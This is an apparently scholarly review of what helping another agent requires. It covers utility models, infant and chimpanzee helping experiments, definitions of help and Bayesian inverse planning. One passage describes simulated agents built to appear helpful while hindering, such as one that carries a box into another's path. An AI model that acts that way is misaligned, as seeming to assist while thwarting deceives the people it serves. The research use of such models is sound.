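# The cognitive capacities needed to help another agent achieve its goals

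## What helping requires beyond pursuing one's own goal

Helping is acting so that another agent comes closer to something it wants. The helper and the recipient may each be a person, an animal or a machine. Psychologists use the term *instrumental helping* for assistance with an action that someone is trying to complete, as distinct from sharing food or comforting a person in distress. Developmental psychologists study how helping begins in small children, social psychologists study when adults help, and AI researchers are interested in it because they build systems meant to assist people. The ability to help, the wish to help and the good that the help does can each be present without the others, although everyday speech does not distinguish them.

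In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 18-month-old children watched an adult with both arms full of books bump into the doors of a closed cabinet, step back and bump into them again. Some of the children walked over and opened the doors. The cognitive scientist Gureckis (2021), in *Deciding how to help*, lists what such a child apparently has to work out: that the adult needs help, that the child could give it, that nobody else in the room is going to, what the adult is after, and what to do about it. The last of these is hard because the child could instead take some of the books, suggest putting them down first, or fetch another grown-up, and these options take very different amounts of effort for someone with little strength for holding books. Gureckis adds that the real process may be simpler than his list. The adult's grunts may amount to a request,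 and a toddler may have seen people open doors for someone whose hands are full often enough to copy them.

Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, sort these demands into two groups. Goal inference is working out what the other is trying to achieve. Even at the cabinet the goal is somewhat uncertain, since a person who bangs into the doors might be trying to get around the cabinet or might be doing it for fun. Means inference is finding the cause of the failure and a remedy for it, then judging whether the remedy is feasible, permitted and worth the effort. It draws on knowledge of the other person, of the physical world and of oneself, such as whether one can reach the handle. Bridgers and Gweon think means inference is often the harder part. People who want help with a broken computer can state their goal in one sentence, but they ask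 for help because they don't know the remedy.

### Another agent's utility inside one's own

An agent pursuing its own goal can be modeled as a planner. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. Utility is a number for how well things go for the agent, usually the reward from reaching the goal minus a penalty for the actions taken along the way. Planning is the search for actions with the highest expected utility. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each combination of state and action. A discount factor, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. For the adult at the cabinet, the states are the possible positions of the adult, the books and the doors, and the transition probabilities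 reflect that someone with no free hand can rarely open the doors. An agent with such a model and enough computing power can pursue its own goal without knowing that other minds exist.

In 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, showed that one can write helping as a problem of the same form by changing what the helper finds rewarding. In simplified notation:

U_helper = w × E[U_recipient] − cost to the helper

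E stands for an expectation. The helper has to predict how the recipient will fare, which requires a model of how the recipient plans. The weight w expresses how much the helper cares about the recipient relative to its own costs.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that having the books on the shelf is worth 10 to the adult. Alone, the adult would have to put the stack down, open the doors and pick the stack up again. That effort takes away 3, leaving 7. If the child opens the doors, the adult keeps the full 10, and the effort of walking over takes away 1 for the child. With w at 0.5, opening the doors is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the child and sitting still is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the child gets up. With w at 0.2, the values are 1 and 1.4, so the child stays on the floor. The two options are equal when w is one third, because w times the adult's gain of 3 then equals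 the child's effort of 1. The comparison with doing nothing needs no separate step, because doing nothing is one of the options in the plan.

Now let w be −0.5. Sitting still gives the child −3.5. Holding the doors shut until the adult gives up gives −1, after a deduction of 1 for the action, so the child holds them shut. The child knows the same things as before about the adult's goal, the doors and the adult's likely next move. The sign of w determines whether the child uses that knowledge to help the adult or to thwart the adult. An agent capable of helping is therefore also capable of hindering, and can hinder while appearing to help. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, give their simulated agents a separate goal of appearing helpful. One of these agents walks to a box as though to clear the other's path, picks it up, and leaves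 it where it blocks the way.

Bridgers and Gweon break helping into separate steps, but a theorist could instead treat it as a single planning problem in which one term refers to somebody else. Gureckis suspects that the difference may be smaller than it looks, and the worked example partly supports him. Once the formula has its numbers, choosing how to help is ordinary planning. But the example assumed those numbers. A real child has to find out that the adult wants the books on the shelf, that the adult's full arms are the problem, and that the doors are not locked. The single-problem view makes these tasks part of building the model, but they remain just as hard.

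### Three concepts of helping

The utility formula describes a fairly sophisticated agent, but there are simpler ways to think about help. In *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023) describe three concepts that an onlooker might use to understand one agent helping another. The first, which they call the mature concept and attribute to adults, treats helping as an action with a second-order goal, meaning a goal whose content depends on another agent's goal. The helper aims to raise the utility of the recipient's action, either by lowering the recipient's costs or by increasing its reward. Costs are usually easier for an onlooker to judge than rewards. A longer path takes more effort for anyone who finds walking tiring, but two phones are not obviously better than one for someone who wants to make a call.

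If helping is understood as *enabling*, the helper makes possible what was impossible before. The onlooker still has to see one agent's goal as part of the other's, but doesn't have to compare amounts, only to recognize that the agent would fail without the helper and succeed with it. This concept leaves out a great deal of ordinary help, such as carrying one of two heavy bags for someone who could have managed both. If helping is understood as *joint action*, the two agents work towards one shared goal and try to keep their combined effort low. The onlooker has to see that their actions fit together, but doesn't need to ask whose goal it was originally.

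Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues compare the mental operations behind the three concepts as follows.

| What the onlooker has to do | Mature concept | Enabling | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh costs and rewards by degree (utility calculus) | needed | not needed | needed |
| Place one agent's goal inside the other's (second-order goal) | needed | needed | not needed |
| Consider an outcome that did not happen (counterfactual outcome) | not needed | needed | not needed |
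| Read both agents' actions as aimed at one shared goal (coordination) | not needed | not needed | needed |

The row on counterfactual outcomes says "not needed" for the mature concept because Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues use this label only for comparing two different outcomes, success and failure. Judging help by the mature concept means comparing the cost of the same outcome with and without help. They agree that all three concepts involve counterfactual reasoning, since anyone who judges that help lowered a cost must have some idea of what the cost would have been.

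These concepts are for recognising help, and giving help also requires other things, such as overcoming shyness or making the effort. Still, each concept suggests a different kind of helper. A helper with only the enabling concept would wait until the recipient was bound to fail. A helper with only the joint-action concept would want the books to reach the shelf, so it might shelve them itself, or give the adult extra work if that reduced the total. Only a helper with the mature concept would keep track of whose goal it is and how much the help is worth to that agent. Even the mature concept fits some adult cases awkwardly. For example, a mother who wraps a scarf around a child impatient to play in the snow makes it harder for the child to do what it is trying to do, but she does so for the child's welfare.

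Hindering is not simply the opposite of helping, because it can be either a goal or a side effect. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues distinguish spite, where an agent aims to lower the other's utility, from competition, where two agents want the same object and one loses because the other succeeds. A negative weight w on the other's utility describes only spite, but an agent with w at zero can do just as much damage while pursuing its own goal.

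### Testing the utility model against visual cues

People might recognize help by reasoning about utility, or they might use a simpler cue, such as a triangle pushing a circle in the direction the circle was already moving. Ullman and colleagues tested these two possibilities with 24 animated scenarios in which a Large and a Small agent moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. Half of the scenarios also included a boulder. Large could push both the boulder and Small. Small could push nothing, and about 40% of its moves failed. Twenty adults watched three shortened versions and the complete version of each scenario, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, they chose one of four goals for Large: the flower, the tree, helping Small or hindering Small.

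The utility model inferred goals by inverse planning, which means finding the goal that would make the observed moves a sensible plan. The rival model used ten visual cues, including how far Large was from Small and how far each was from the flower and the tree, and the researchers fitted its weights to the participants' average answers. Over all goals, the two models had similar correlations with human judgement, 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. The cue model did slightly better on the flower and the tree but worse on the social goals. Its correlation was 0.67 for helping and 0.66 for hindering, compared with 0.86 and 0.81 for inverse planning. In many clips where people were sure that Large was helping, or sure that it was hindering, the cue model rated the two about equally likely.

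The cue model also generalized poorly. When the researchers fitted it on scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's answers fell to 0.42. When they did the reverse, it fell to 0.36. This is the more telling result, because actions that help need not share any movement. Pushing someone forward, clearing a path and stepping aside can all help in the right situation.

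The utility model also failed to match people's judgments in a scenario where Large pushes Small, who is already close to the flower, and then walks off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because Small would have got there anyway and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with a goal they think the other is very unlikely to reach. The model cannot explain this because, in it, the helper gains only from rewards the recipient has some chance of getting. Both cases suggest that people value progress toward a goal, or the gesture of helping, beyond its expected payoff. The experiment had a small sample of twenty people, and "help" was on the list of answers, so it cannot show that they would have thought of helping unprompted. It also tested only whether people recognize helping,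 which is much easier than working out how to help.

### Intended help, actual help and readiness to help

A helper with the right w can still fail to help. Wu and colleagues give the example of a young child who tries to help a parent with the grocery shopping but slows everything down. Inverse planning recovers the child's intention, but finding out whether the child helped requires considering how the shopping would have gone without the child.

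Their experiments tested whether people make this comparison. A blue agent that could move boxes interacted with a red agent that had to reach a star before time ran out, and participants judged either blue's intention, whether red would have succeeded without blue, or how responsible blue was for the result. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, judged intention alone predicted responsibility with a correlation of 0.90, the counterfactual judgment alone with 0.68, and both together with 0.93. In the second, with 150 participants and agents that reasoned about each other, the correlations were 0.83, 0.86 and 0.92. Adding the counterfactual judgment to intention therefore improved the prediction in both experiments, though only slightly in the simpler first one. The experimenters never asked directly whether blue had *helped*, so applying these results to the everyday meaning of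 the word rests partly on argument. In a third experiment, red failed after an earlier round had shown whether blue was friendly. Participants who had seen that round held red far more responsible than those who had not (72.7 against 44.0 on a scale of 100), so whether help works depends partly on how the recipient responds to it.

The philosophical literature on help is thin, but one analysis differs usefully from the counterfactual test. Raimo Tuomela required in 2000 that the helper intend to contribute to the recipient's goal and that the recipient accept the contribution. Bottazzi and Troquard drop both requirements in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*. On their definition, helper *a* successfully helps recipient *b* to bring about a result if *a* sees to it that, if *b* tries for the result, it comes about, and *b* does try. The recipient may be unwilling to take this help or may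 never learn of it.

Helping also includes being ready to step in. Bottazzi and Troquard borrow a case from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son is learning to eat with a spoon. The father watches, and whenever the spoon misses, he puts the food in the boy's mouth. When the spoon hits, the father does nothing, but they hold that he has still helped because he was the back-up. By Wu and colleagues' test, he made no difference to that mouthful. Both judgments sound right because the utility formula uses an expectation (the E). Before the spoon moves, the father's readiness raises the chance that the boy gets fed, even if it later turns out that the boy didn't need him.

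Because the definition does not require intention, it also counts a football defender as helping the attacker when the ball bounces off him into his own net. This is too broad for a study of mental capacities, since a goalpost could help in the same way. Helping can also go wrong when it is intentional. In a television commercial, a jogger stretches with his hands against his car, which is parked near a cliff. A passing driver thinks he is trying to push the car over the edge, stops, and does it for him. The driver is willing and able to help, but he is wrong about the jogger's goal. To cover such cases, Bottazzi and Troquard add the helper's beliefs to the logic, so that the helper acts on what it believes the recipient is trying to do. In their description of the cabinet scene, the toddler sees to it that the cabinet is open if the toddler believes that the adult is trying to open it. This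 description does not depend on whether the adult really is trying, so it still applies to the experiment, where the adult may only have been acting.

On one view, helping something only makes sense if one sees it as pursuing a goal. Yet it seems possible to help a country with economic advice or military aid without simply helping each of its citizens, and it is easy to help a tree by watering it, clearing parasites off its bark and cutting away dead branches. Defenders of the view can answer that we treat the tree as if it had aims. It takes in water and produces seeds, which would not happen by chance, and helping it means making it more successful at this. They can also answer that one can help a country without knowing its particular goals, because money and power are useful for almost any goal it might have. Another option is to widen the definition of help from agents with goals to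 any system that reliably tends towards certain states.

Bottazzi and Troquard's definition excludes a tree because a tree does not try to do anything. The utility formula includes a tree once someone assigns it a utility, but the helper is then serving whatever that person chose. This hardly matters for a tree, but it matters a great deal for a country, because a government and its opponents would assign different utilities, and military aid may count as help under one and harm under the other.

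### How far researchers have neglected helping

Many researchers who work on helping say that it is understudied. According to the abstract of a US National Science Foundation grant to New York University, most research in cognitive science has dealt with individual learning and decision making, so little is known about the computations behind helping. Kumar and Steyvers, who study helpers in a game where one player has a secret goal for moving blocks around a grid, call the cognitive mechanisms of helping "relatively underexplored". The Templeton World Charity Foundation goes further on its page for a caregiving project, stating that no formal models capture the reasoning behind caregiving decisions. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues say that the mechanisms by which infants understand help have been neglected, and Bottazzi and Troquard make a similar point about the study of helping in philosophy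 outside ethics.

All of these authors had a reason to point to a gap, because they were proposing to fill it. The NSF abstract contains no count of publications or other measure, and the claim is false for helping in general. Social psychologists have studied for decades why bystanders do or do not step in, and John Darley and Bibb Latané published their work on emergencies in the 1960s. Teaching material covers the subject too, as in Noba's *Helping and Prosocial Behavior*. Computational work also exists, including a 2009 model by Ullman and colleagues. More recently, Rushworth and Lockwood, with colleagues, had 510 people watch a film and decide when to interrupt it for a benefit to themselves or to someone else, then fitted computational models to the choices. *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person* (Osborn Popp and Gureckis, 2024) paired people in a video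 game to see how various drawbacks of helping affect the decision to help.

Most of the older work asks whether people will help and why, often by giving them a plain choice between helping and not helping, or an economic game in which the helpful option is obvious. Such tasks measure something like w, but they reveal little about how a helper works out what the other agent wants and which action would serve it. Bridgers and Gweon single out this ability as understudied, and a machine would need it even if its designers had settled its motives. It has probably been studied less than individual planning and learning, although none of the work cited here has measured the difference.

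| Part of acting | In pursuing one's own goal | What helping adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent already has it | Finding out the recipient's goal and making it the content of one's own |
| Utility | Own reward minus own cost | The recipient's reward and cost, with a weight |
| Model of the world | Where one's own actions lead | What the recipient can do from there, and at what effort |
| Model of other agents | Needed only if they get in the way | A prediction of the recipient's plans, including its response to the help |
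| Diagnosis of failure | Why one's own action did not work | Why the recipient's did not: an obstacle, lack of strength or lack of knowledge |
| Planning | A search for the best actions | The same search over two agents' actions, with standing by among the options |
| Test of success | The goal came about | The recipient did better than it would have done without the help |

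## What infants and chimpanzees show about the parts of helping

If helping combines several abilities with a wish to use them, a young child or an ape might have some of these and lack others. Psychologists can look for such gaps by giving the same child or ape different kinds of problems to solve for someone else. Their experiments also address the evolutionary question of whether other species help strangers, which takes effort and brings no immediate return. Some theorists have held that only humans do.

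### Ten tasks for 18-month-olds

The cabinet scene is one of ten tasks that Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave to 24 children aged 18 months. In these tasks, a man the child had just met could not reach an object, ran into an obstacle, got the wrong result or used the wrong means. Each task also had a control version with the same objects but no problem. In one task, the man either dropped a marker by accident and tried unsuccessfully to reach it, or threw it on the floor on purpose. Twelve children saw the problem and the other twelve saw the control version, so children who simply liked picking things up would do it equally often in both. The man never rewarded or praised anyone for helping.

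| Kind of problem | Children helped more than in the control version | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Paper ball, marker, clothespin | Cap |
| Physical obstacle | Closed cabinet | Chair with something on the seat |
| Wrong result | Book slipping off a stack | Clips |
| Wrong means | Spoon in a box with a flap | Rake |

The children helped in six of the ten tasks, including at least one for every kind of problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help. For the first ten seconds the man looked only at the object, not at the child, and 84% of the helping acts came in that time.

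Warneken and Tomasello gave the same basic tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker as the person needing help. All three helped when she was reaching for something. Out of 13 possible occasions, they handed the object over 5, 10 and 9 times when she needed it and 0, 3 and 0 times in the control version. They did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem, even in two extra tasks that made the problem more obvious and gave them longer to respond.

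Warneken and Tomasello conclude that children and chimpanzees are both willing to help, but that chimpanzees are worse at seeing what someone needs. Both the goal and the way to help are easier to see when someone reaches for an object than when a man bumps into a cabinet. They also allow that children may simply be more inclined to help. Three chimpanzees are too few to decide between these explanations, and people had previously rewarded all three for handing over things they were already holding.

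### Varying the need and the reward separately

A year later, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) reported a larger experiment in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*. They tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 36 children aged 18 months. One experimenter snatched a stick (or, for the children, a pen) from another and put it where only the chimpanzee or child could get it. The second experimenter then either reached for the object or only looked at it, and either held up a reward or offered none. The chimpanzees' reward was a piece of banana, and the children's was a toy cube they needed for a game they enjoyed. Each of the four combinations was tested with nine chimpanzees and nine children, who had ten trials each.

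Both species helped more when the recipient reached, and the reward made no difference to either. When the recipient reached, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 children helped at least once. Overall, 18 chimpanzees and 22 children helped at least once, which leaves only six of 18 in each species who helped when nobody reached. The children needed less prompting. In the first half-minute, before the recipient began calling them by name, children gave 77% of their help and chimpanzees gave 47% of theirs.

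The researchers then retested the chimpanzees and children who had helped, this time making the object harder to get. Chimpanzees had to climb to a passage 2.5 metres up, and children had to clamber over obstacles. Both kept helping without reward, but whether the recipient reached for the object no longer affected whether they helped. The researchers suggest that the helpers had learned from the earlier trials that the recipient wanted the object. A habit of handing it over would produce the same result, so this experiment is stronger evidence that they will help when it takes a little effort than that they understood the recipient's goal.

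In a third experiment, the recipient was another chimpanzee. Nine chimpanzees could each pull out a peg to release the chain on a door. In some trials, an unrelated group member was trying to get through that door to food. In control trials, the food was behind a different door that neither could open. The helpers learned to tell the two situations apart over the session. They released the chain in 67% of the first two trials in which it was useful and 89% of the last two, while the rate in control trials fell from 56% to 39%. The helpers did not beg for a share of the food afterwards.

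Pulling a peg is a different action from pushing at a door, so the helpers were not simply copying the recipient. But the researchers chose these nine chimpanzees because they already knew how to work the mechanism, so the animals had to recognize when the recipient needed the door open but did not have to work out how to open it. This may be why they succeeded when the three human-raised chimpanzees had failed with a cabinet, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

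### Knowing a goal without serving it

Infants much younger than these can tell what a person is reaching for. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, found that infants who understand such a goal need more than the wish to help before they can help someone achieve it. They first checked that 14-month-olds understood a simple goal. A woman repeatedly reached for one of two toys, a ball or a bear, until the toddlers lost interest. Then the toys changed places. The toddlers looked longer when she reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in its new place, which suggests that they saw her reaching as aimed at a particular toy.

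Another group of 14-month-olds saw her make the same choice three times. The two objects were then moved out of her sight and reach, and she held out her hand and asked the child for help. The toddlers gave her something in 72% of these trials, but over four trials they gave her the chosen object 1.28 times on average and the other one 1.61 times. A third group watched her reach as many as twelve times beforehand and still did not reliably choose the right object (1.83 against 1.28). Two-year-olds gave her the right object 2.78 times and the wrong one 1.56 times, sometimes handing over both, but they showed no reliable preference on their first attempt.

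Hobbs and Spelke tested whether the younger toddlers knew what the woman wanted but thought a new toy would be more fun for her. This time, she could see both objects and reached towards one as she asked for help. The 14-month-olds tended to give her the object she was reaching for. They did this just as often when all her earlier reaches had been for the other object, so they were neither looking for novelty nor using her earlier reaches to decide. Hobbs and Spelke conclude that the younger toddlers either don't expect people to keep wanting the same thing, or don't yet understand that helping means serving the other person's goal, or both.

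A toddler can give a woman what she is reaching for just by reaching for the same object, without needing a second-order goal. This also suggests caution about the 2007 experiment, which had only one object to hand over and counted any giving as correct. Hobbs and Spelke tested only 18 toddlers in most experiments, so a weak ability could have gone unnoticed. They also excluded children who would not hand over anything, including 13 from the last experiment, so the high rates of giving describe only toddlers who were willing to take part.

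### Finding a remedy

In most of the tasks in which the 18-month-olds did not help, the man's goal seems plain. Bridgers and Gweon discuss each of these tasks in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, and they think the goal in the clips task may have been too clear. Some clips were already lined up on a board and three were not, so children may have thought the man wanted those three on the board too, even in the control version, where he had put them beside it on purpose.

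The children gave little or no help with the rake, the chair or the cap. They had been given a chance to open the cabinet doors before the cabinet test, and they had lifted the flap before the flap test. But they had only watched someone else use the rake, and they had never taken anything off the chair. The cap belonged to the man, and the children may have wondered whether they were allowed to touch it. Bridgers and Gweon admit that these comparisons are speculative. Nobody had assigned the practice at random, so one can't tell whether the children failed to think of the remedy, doubted that they could carry it out, or found these tasks less interesting. An experimenter could find out by letting half the children try the rake first.

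Bridgers and Gweon also describe an experiment they ran with a colleague that keeps the goal constant. Two- and three-year-olds learned about three toys, each with a yellow button that should play music and a red one that did nothing. One toy was broken, so neither button worked. A woman who knew none of this said she wanted music, pressed a button, got no music and asked for help. If she had pressed yellow, the children fetched her a different toy. If she had pressed red, they turned her toy over and showed her the yellow button. She had stated the same goal in both cases, so the difference in their help must come from working out why she had failed.

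A child who knows how to help may still not find it worth the effort. Toddlers are less likely to help when they have to carry something heavy, although this changes as they get stronger. An observer who counts only acts of help can't distinguish a child who can't lift the object from one who doesn't see the problem or one who doesn't care.

*A construct divided* (Dunfield, 2014) proposes three requirements for helping that distinguish these cases. A helper must recognize that someone has a problem, determine its cause and a fitting response, and be motivated to act. Dunfield illustrates the second requirement with a crying person whose stomach is rumbling. Food helps if the person is upset from hunger, but if distress has spoiled their appetite, comfort has to come first. In these terms, Hobbs and Spelke's 14-month-olds saw that the woman needed something and were motivated to respond, but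 misjudged what to give her.

Dunfield also separates helping, which responds to a failed action, from sharing, which responds to a lack of something the person wants, and comforting, which responds to distress. She argues that the three are distinct because they appear at different ages and a child who often does one does not necessarily do the others. Bridgers and Gweon doubt that this evidence is enough, because studies that compare the three usually test helping with an out-of-reach task, in which both the goal and the remedy are obvious. Children share more when the experimenter holds out a hand, which makes her wish equally obvious. A child can also respond to the same problem in different ways. If someone's toy won't play, the child could fix it, explain the buttons, lend another toy or console the owner. So the differences in age may partly reflect how hard it is to find the right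 response in each task.

### Do children understand help as making things easier?

Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, tested whether infants and preschoolers already have the mature, utility-based concept of helping. Groups of 24 infants aged 12 months watched cartoons in which one figure had to take a long route around a wall to reach a strawberry unless a second figure opened a shorter one. If the infants thought the second figure was saving the first one effort, they should look longer when the second figure did something less useful.

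Infants showed no sign of expecting a helper to save effort for a figure heading for a strawberry. In one experiment, the helper opened either the door to a short path or, for the same effort, the door to a longer one. The infants looked for 17.8 and 20.8 seconds, respectively. The Bayes factor, which expresses how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 0.54. Values below 1 favor no difference, but this one is close to undecided. In the next experiment, the helper removed either the obstacle in the figure's way or one that was blocking nothing. Looking times were nearly identical, at 16.4 and 15.9 seconds, and the Bayes factor was 0.11, so the data were about nine times more likely if there was no difference. In a control experiment, infants looked much longer when the figure took a needless detour, with a Bayes factor of 324, so they understood its goal and expected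 it to save its own effort.

This result is hard to reconcile with an earlier one that Hobbs and Spelke describe. Ten-month-olds preferred a character that opened the way to the object another character had chosen before, but only if the character who helped had watched that choice. The 10-month-olds picked a character they liked, which an infant might be able to do without a concept of saved effort, whereas the 12-month-olds had to expect a particular action.

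Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues then tested 64 three-year-olds by video call. The children met a round creature that liked apples. Two rocks blocked two gaps in a wall, and each child chose which rock to move. Moving the nearer rock would shorten the creature's walk, but the children chose it 59% of the time when there was one apple and 45% when there was an apple behind each gap. Neither figure differs clearly from guessing. In other scenes, two more creatures moved rocks and the child had to say which one had helped. The children picked the one that had shortened the path 61% of the time when the other had moved an irrelevant rock and 64% when the other had blocked the way. Both results are above chance, though the first is only barely so. In the scene with the irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 children initially answered that both had helped.

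The researchers conclude that three-year-olds have a utility-based concept of helping but may count any improvement as help, not just the biggest one. The evidence for this is modest. The questions about who helped always came second, where children in pilot tests had answered them better. The researchers also use the choice of rocks to argue that children don't see helping as joint action, since partners minimizing their total effort would move the nearer rock. But they suggest elsewhere that three-year-olds may not yet be able to compare two possible actions. If so, the children would have failed at this choice whichever concept of helping they had.

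### Concern, completed goals or company

Children might help because they care about the other person, because they like to see a goal completed no matter whose it is, or because they enjoy doing things with people. Any of these motives would lead a toddler to pick up a marker that someone dropped.

The 2006 and 2007 experiments are the main evidence for concern. Children helped strangers, a reward did not make them help more, and they mostly did not intervene when the man had intended the result. Dunfield also cites a finding that two-year-olds showed signs of physical arousal when someone failed to complete a goal, and that the arousal fell once the person got help, whether from the child or from someone else. These children seem to have wanted the problem solved without needing to solve it themselves. But we would expect the same response from a child who dislikes seeing tasks left unfinished.

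Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) reported that 18-month-olds helped ball-shaped objects complete what seemed to be the objects' goals. Since a ball is an odd thing to feel concern for, this suggests that the toddlers helped because they wanted to see the goals completed. However, the experiment does not entirely rule out concern, because a toddler who thinks a ball is trying to get somewhere may also think it minds failing.

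Children may also help because they want company. Bridgers and Gweon cite a study in which children were more likely to help someone who had played back and forth with them than someone who had only played alongside them. This motive would also fit Hobbs and Spelke's 14-month-olds, who readily gave the woman something, whether or not it was the right object. She clapped and thanked them either way. But a wish for company does not explain why 18-month-olds fetched a marker the man had dropped and left one he had thrown away, since bringing him either would have started an exchange. It could make children more willing to help without enabling them to recognize when help is needed.

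A robot can produce help-like behavior without any of these motives. In *Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Imre, Oztop and colleagues (2018) programmed a humanoid upper body to watch a person handling objects on a table. The robot uses the same system to plan its own movements and to predict where the person's hand is going. It narrows down the possibilities based on what can be done with each object. When the predicted result does not occur, the robot plans its own action to achieve that result, and this action need not resemble the person's. The design includes a component for the robot's own goals, but Imre and colleagues left it switched off.

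They propose that infants may help in a similar way, by automatically adopting the goal they predict for someone else, and that adults learn to hold this impulse back. This would explain several of the findings above, since such a system would respond to reaching, ignore a banana, treat a ball like a person and stop once somebody else had finished the job. But the robot adopts other people's goals because its designers built it to, and another mechanism could produce the same behavior in infants. The robot does show that helping behavior alone is not proof of concern.

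### How large is the gap between humans and apes?

Tomasello and others theorize that human cooperation rests on altruistic motives that other apes lack. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, argue that this theory depends on a selective reading of the evidence. Chimpanzees have unlocked doors for one another and passed on tools that another needed. They help more when the other asks openly, and defenders of the theory take this to mean that only humans help unprompted. Sauciuc and Persson see only a difference of degree, and say that chimpanzees help in a wider range of situations than toddlers do. They base this comparison on many separate studies combined, but in the one set of tasks that both species attempted in 2006, the children helped with more kinds of problem. They do accept that human cooperation has developed far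 beyond that of apes.

Their objections are stronger about food sharing. In a common test, a chimpanzee can pull in either a tray that feeds only itself or one that also feeds a neighbor, and in several studies chimpanzees chose without regard to the neighbor. Small children are not consistently generous in such tests either, although researchers have contrasted their generosity with the chimpanzees' behavior. Eighteen-month-olds chose at random, two-year-olds were generous only when the adult said she wanted the food, and in some studies even five-year-olds were not generous. In a simpler version with tokens and a partner close by, chimpanzees did favor the option that fed both. The way a group lives also matters, as three groups at a single sanctuary differed in how often they would press a button that gave juice only to others. Because chimpanzee groups vary and most of the children in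 these comparisons come from Western societies, neither sample represents its whole species.

Many of these tests also rely on the animal understanding the apparatus. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, note that many researchers let their animals experience what each tray or token did but never checked whether the animals understood it. In such a test, a chimpanzee that doesn't know which tray feeds its neighbor will look the same as one that doesn't care whether its neighbor is fed.

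Marshall-Pescini and colleagues report in their review that primates more closely related to humans are not consistently more generous. When researchers gave 15 primate species the chance to pull food towards others in their group, the best predictor of generosity was how much animals other than the mother help to care for the young. The reviewers take such findings to suggest that generosity may not require complex cognition. Handing out food is easier than working out why somebody's action has failed, so a species could be very willing to provide for others and still be poor at instrumental helping.

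## Inferring another agent's goal from what it does and says

Most help depends on working out what the recipient wants, often from a few movements or half a sentence, though an animal that pulls food towards its neighbors hardly needs to do this. A helper can use inverse planning, which works back from an agent's actions to its goal. Ullman and colleagues used this method to judge whether one figure in a maze was trying to help another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision, which works back from an image to the scene behind it. Working back to a goal is harder than planning towards one because many goals can fit the same action.

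### The calculation

The helper starts with a list of goals the recipient might have and a prior, which is the probability it gives each goal before seeing anything. It also needs a planner, meaning a way to calculate the cheapest course of action for each goal on the list. When the recipient acts, the helper works out how much effort the action would waste under each goal, and shifts probability towards the goals under which it wastes little. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

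P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The helper multiplies the two terms on the right for every goal, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The first of these terms is the likelihood, and a simple formula for it is:

P(actions | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

The extra cost is the total cost of the recipient's route to the goal minus the cost of the lowest-cost route. The exponential term, exp, equals 1 when there is no extra cost and shrinks quickly as the extra cost grows, at a rate set by β.

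Suppose a man stands in the middle of a corridor with a kitchen at the left end and a workshop at the right, and the helper thinks he is equally likely to want either. He takes a step to the left. This wastes no steps if he wants the kitchen, but two if he wants the workshop, the one he took and the one back. With β at 1, the likelihoods are exp(0) = 1 for the kitchen and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for the workshop, so the probability that he wants the kitchen is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. A second step to the left raises it to about 0.98. With β at 0.5, the first step raises it only to about 0.73, and it takes two steps to reach 0.88. If the helper had started with a probability of 0.2 for the kitchen, perhaps because the man had just eaten, one step at β = 1 would have raised it only to about 0.65.

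### What β assumes about the recipient

β describes how reliably the recipient chooses the cheapest action. At zero, the recipient moves at random, so a step to the left is no evidence of anything. At very high values, the recipient almost never wastes a step, so a single one is close to proof. A helper whose β is too high will set off for the kitchen because the man stepped aside to let someone pass. A helper whose β is too low will still be unsure when he opens the fridge.

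The formula also assumes that the recipient knows how good each action is and errs only at random, making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Many real errors don't fit this assumption. Someone may take the long way round every day because they wrongly believe the short way is closed, or may always underestimate how long a job will take.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a helper that starts with a range of values for β and revises them together with its estimate of the goal, so it can come to treat someone who dithers as a less reliable planner. The helper assumes that people search around their present position, act, and then search again from wherever they end up, rather than solving the whole problem before moving. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues chose this method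 to save computation, but it is probably also closer to how people plan. A person who looks only a few steps ahead will sometimes walk into a dead end, and an observer who allows for this will not conclude that the person wanted to go there.

### Plan recognition as planning

Computer scientists call this task plan recognition. Most older programs compared behavior with a library of plans, usually written by hand, so they could recognize only the plans in the library. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with an ordinary planning program, which needs only a description of the possible actions and their effects. Their method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with other actions in between that the observer missed.

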